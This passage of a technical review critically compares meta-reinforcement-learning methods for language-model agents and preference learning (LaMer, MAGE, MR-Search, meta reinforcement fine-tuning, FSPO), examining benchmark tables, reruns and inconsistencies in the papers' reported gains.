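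### One attempt or three

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved within one, two or three attempts (pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3). The ordinary agent is the best of the four that Jiang and colleagues trained with standard reinforcement learning.

| Task | Agent | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
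| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer is 7.9 points behind on MineSweeper and 5.6 behind on Webshop on the first attempt, but within three attempts it is 19.3 points ahead on MineSweeper and 13.9 ahead on Webshop. The paper's abstract swaps these two gains, giving 14% for MineSweeper and 19% for Webshop, and the March 2026 version still has the mistake.

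The ordinary agent gains little from trying again. In MineSweeper, it solved about 6% of the boards it failed at first when given two more attempts, while LaMer solved 54% of its own first failures. On Webshop, the figures are 7% and 66%. The ordinary agent's actions also varied less than LaMer's from one attempt to the next, so it probably often repeated its mistakes.

The three-attempt score is the right one if the user can restart the same task and the agent finds out that it failed. MineSweeper meets both conditions in this test. The mines stay in place between attempts, so an agent that has just hit one knows where it is, whereas a person who loses normally gets a new board. On Webshop, the agent learns from the test that it bought the wrong item. In a real shop, the agent might not find out, and the customer would have to return the item.

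LaMer may still be the better choice when failures are serious. With a limit of two attempts on Webshop, it would fail about 48 times per 100 tasks and the ordinary agent about 52, because LaMer fails more often on the first attempt but more than makes up for it on the second. The first-attempt score matters most when a failure can't be undone or nobody notices it.

Meta-RL doesn't always lower the first-attempt score. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, LaMer scored 17.6% on Sokoban and 47.7% on MineSweeper, against 5.9% and 39.1% for the agent trained with ordinary RL. But the ordinary agent's Sokoban score was so low that its training may simply have gone badly.

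### What the ordinary agent could see

In the main comparison, only LaMer had access to a record of its earlier attempts, so its lead over the ordinary agent combines the effects of training and memory. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary agent the same kind of record of past actions and reflections. Its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop.

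LaMer's lead is then 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, and these are the fairer figures. About a third of its original lead on Sokoban and a quarter on MineSweeper came from access to the record. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because the ordinary agent hadn't practised with such a record in training. The comparison also doesn't show whether LaMer's advantage comes from carrying reward back or just from practice at reading reflections.

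The content of the memory matters too. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of LaMer that kept only the past actions or only the reflections.

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both, as in the main results | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on all three tasks, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. On Sokoban, LaMer without reflections did worse than the ordinary agent, so several linked attempts aren't enough by themselves to improve performance.

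LaMer's training also took about twice as long, although both methods used the same number of attempts per update. Attempts in a series have to run one after another, while independent ones can run at the same time. Jiang and colleagues don't report how well the ordinary agent would do with twice the training time.

### Household tasks left out of training

The best evidence that LaMer's gain carries over to new types of task comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. On cooling an object and putting it away, agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On putting away two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

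The ordinary agent averaged 83% on the four familiar types of chore, and LaMer averaged 94%. On the two new types, the averages were 47% and 66%. LaMer's score fell by about 29 points and the ordinary agent's by 36, so LaMer's advantage grew. The new chores weren't very different from the old ones, though, since the agents had practised heating objects and putting them away. The agents presumably had three attempts, as in the main results, in which case the scores include the benefit of retrying. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary agent fine-tuned on the new chores, the baseline that critics of meta-RL recommend.

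The advantage didn't grow everywhere. On the hardest MineSweeper boards, with more mines than in training, LaMer's lead shrank to about 5 points.

### A less favourable rerun

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained the same Qwen3-4B model with a different reward. Each attempt earns the change in result since the previous attempt. Over three attempts, the rewards add up to

R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(3) − R(2)] = R(3)

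so only the last result counts and the agent can use the earlier attempts to explore. This is exactly true only without a discount. MAGE uses a γ of 0.6, so when training assigns credit to the first attempt, that attempt's own result keeps a weight of 0.4.

Yang and colleagues also reran LaMer and ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates in the final attempt of a series.

| Method | Sokoban | Webshop | ALFWorld | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker |
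|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 71.9% | 79.7% | 88.3% | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| LaMer | 68.8% | 70.3% | 89.8% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MAGE | 77.3% | 100% | 91.4% | 67.2% | 65.6% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer does worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban and Webshop, two tasks on which it had a clear lead in the original paper by Jiang and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so this isn't a neutral replication. They also let the model reason at length before acting, which Jiang and colleagues did not. That change may explain why the agent trained with ordinary RL did so much better on Sokoban than in the original paper, leaving less room for meta-RL to improve on it.

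Many of the differences are also small given the size of the test. Yang and colleagues evaluated with a single seed, and each test probably had 128 tasks, since every figure in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 128. If so, LaMer trailed by four puzzles on Sokoban, and even its 9-point deficit on Webshop is within the usual margin of error of about 10 points. The rerun therefore casts doubt on LaMer's advantage but doesn't show that ordinary training is better.

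The oddest discrepancy is in learning between attempts. In the original paper, LaMer's success on Webshop rose by 21 points over three attempts. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent with a LaMer-style reward, it rose by less than one point. A difference this large suggests that some detail of the set-up, not just chance, determines whether the method works on Webshop.

MAGE's 100% success rate on Webshop also depends on the number of attempts. It solved 66.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and reached 100% by the fifth, two more attempts than it had in training. On Sokoban, its success rate on the first attempt was 40.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that MAGE may trail other methods in the first two attempts and ask readers to judge it from the third onwards.

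The tic-tac-toe result is more informative about what meta-RL adds. The agent plays several games against an opponent whose style is unknown to it and stays the same throughout. Both meta-RL methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a margin too large to explain easily by chance. In Kuhn poker, a simple card game, prompting without any training achieved 64.8%, close to what Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum, so training could add little.

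### Reflection without a signal of failure

Someone who asks a factual question usually can't tell the model that its first answer was wrong. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested meta-RL without this feedback. The agent, MR-Search, looks up information in Wikipedia, answers, reflects, and searches again. During the test, it is never told whether an answer was correct, and only its last answer counts, so it gets no advantage from having several chances to be right.

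With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search averaged 46.0% over seven sets of questions, while Search-R1, a search agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged 42.1%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 41.4% and 34.7%. The abstract reports these gains of 3.9 and 6.7 points as relative improvements of 9.2% and 19.3%.

The size of the first gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives the larger Search-R1 an average of 43.5%, which would reduce the gain to 2.5 points, or 5.7% in relative terms. That table also includes the test that was missing for LaMer, in which the agent trains with several attempts and reflections but γ is zero. This agent scored 43.8%, so practice at reflecting added little or nothing to the higher Search-R1 score, and carrying reward back added another 2.2 points.

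MR-Search searches more per question than Search-R1, so Xiao and colleagues also let Search-R1 reflect and try again, but it improved only marginally. Taking the most common of several independent Search-R1 answers also fell short of MR-Search. Extra searching alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

They also tried giving no reward for the early attempts, so that the agent could explore freely. This raised the score from 41.3% to 43.2% on a harder set of questions that need long searches, but lowered it on all seven other sets. An agent gains little from using its first attempt to explore if it can already find most answers on that attempt.

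### Attempts inside a single answer

A reasoning model often abandons one approach and starts another within the same answer. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, treat each stretch of reasoning as an episode. To analyze existing models, they divided the text at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then made the models stop after a given number of episodes and answer immediately, to see whether further reasoning had helped.

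They measure wasted effort by cumulative regret, which in simplified form is

regret = sum over episodes of (best achievable chance of success − chance if the model answered now)

If the model's chance of a correct answer is 20%, 50%, 50% and 90% after four successive episodes, and 90% was achievable throughout, the regret is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.5. A model that also starts at 20% but reaches 90% in the second episode and stays there has a regret of 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both the same reward if both end with the right answer.

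Meta reinforcement fine-tuning adds a progress bonus equal to the change in the chance of success during each episode. In the first case, the bonuses for the second, third and fourth episodes are 0.3, 0 and 0.4. This rewards the model for episodes that raise the chance of success and gives it less incentive to continue when it is making no progress.

Qu and colleagues report a "2-3x relative gain in performance" over ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The ratio compares how much each method improved accuracy. If the starting model scored 40% and ordinary training raised that to 42%, a gain two to three times as large would raise it to between 44% and 46%. Their models also needed about a third fewer tokens to match the performance of ordinary training (a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency).

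Unlike LaMer's score, this result doesn't depend on how many attempts the user allows, because the model gives one final answer. A sceptic could still call the method ordinary reinforcement learning with a more detailed reward, rather than meta-learning. The comparison supports that reward either way. However, measuring progress takes extra computing during training, since the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning.

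### Learning a new reward from fewer comparisons

Meta-learning and RLHF can be combined by treating each new set of preferences as a task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied MAML to the reward model instead of the policy. They trained the reward model on comparisons from ten robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, so that a few gradient steps could adapt it to a new task. They then used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train the robot on the adapted reward. Each time new comparisons came in, they reset the reward model to its meta-trained starting point and adapted it again to all the comparisons so far.

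On six new tasks, this method needed one-twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each reward from scratch, was allowed. It reached almost 100% success on nearly all of them. The twentyfold reduction applies only to each new task, because it excludes the comparisons from the ten earlier tasks. A better baseline started from the same meta-trained reward model but continued training it as comparisons arrived. It generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method, which suggests that part of the gain came from the full method's repeated adaptation.

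A program, not a person, made the comparisons behind the factor of 20, and it always chose the clip with the higher true reward. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250. Hejna and Sadigh consider about 100 a reasonable number to ask of a person.

Hejna and Sadigh therefore also ran four simpler tests with human feedback. People found many of the comparisons hard, because the algorithm picked pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and mixed in more random ones. Their method did better than PEBBLE overall, but it had a weakness in the door-closing task. PEBBLE made good progress by slamming the robot's arm into the door, while the meta-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning the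 reward from scratch to work better for a task very unlike those used in meta-training.

### Simulated users and real ones

A single reward model can leave a minority of users with answers they don't like, and meta-learning can help a model adapt to each person. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) treats each user as a separate task. The model reads a few of the user's past choices between answers, then writes an answer to suit that person. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (*FSPO*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way on more than a million preferences from simulated users. The method combines meta-learning with preference data, but it uses a relative of DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

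The number of past choices limits what the model can learn about someone. Eight choices, each between two answers, can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. Singh and colleagues varied the simulated users but let their tastes overlap, so that the model could apply what it learned from some users to others.

The abstract reports a win rate of 87% with simulated users and 70% with real ones. The closest comparison in the detailed results is on general questions. All win rates in this table are against the original Llama model.

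| Method | Judged for | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with a few of the user's choices in its prompt | Simulated users | 63.2% |
| Preference training without personalisation | Simulated users | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Simulated users | 82.6% |
| FSPO | Real users | 68.2% |

The 1,500 people behind the 82.6% win rate were simulated, although one sentence in the paper calls them "real users". An AI judge compared the answers on their behalf, following the same procedure that had labelled the training data, so the win rate partly shows how well the model learned the preferences that the judge attributes to each user. Singh and colleagues also dropped comparisons in which reordering the answers changed the judge's verdict. This makes the verdicts more reliable but probably removes many close cases, which would otherwise pull the win rate towards 50%.

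The real users were 50 people from Prolific, who first made some choices for the model to learn from and then compared answers to 11 questions. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% with a supervised model. The paper gives the first figure as ± 1.9 points, but even 550 independent comparisons would have a 95% margin of about ±4, so this is probably one standard error. Either way, people clearly preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's. FSPO's win rate was 18 points above 50% with real users and 33 points above with simulated ones, so its lead with real users was a little more than half as large.

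The human study does not show whether people liked the personalisation. Preference training without it had a 72.4% win rate with simulated users, but Singh and colleagues did not show that model's answers to real users. Neither baseline in the human study had this further round of preference training, so the general improvement from it could account for much or even all of the 68.2%. A direct test would show each person two FSPO answers, one based on their own choices and one based on a stranger's.
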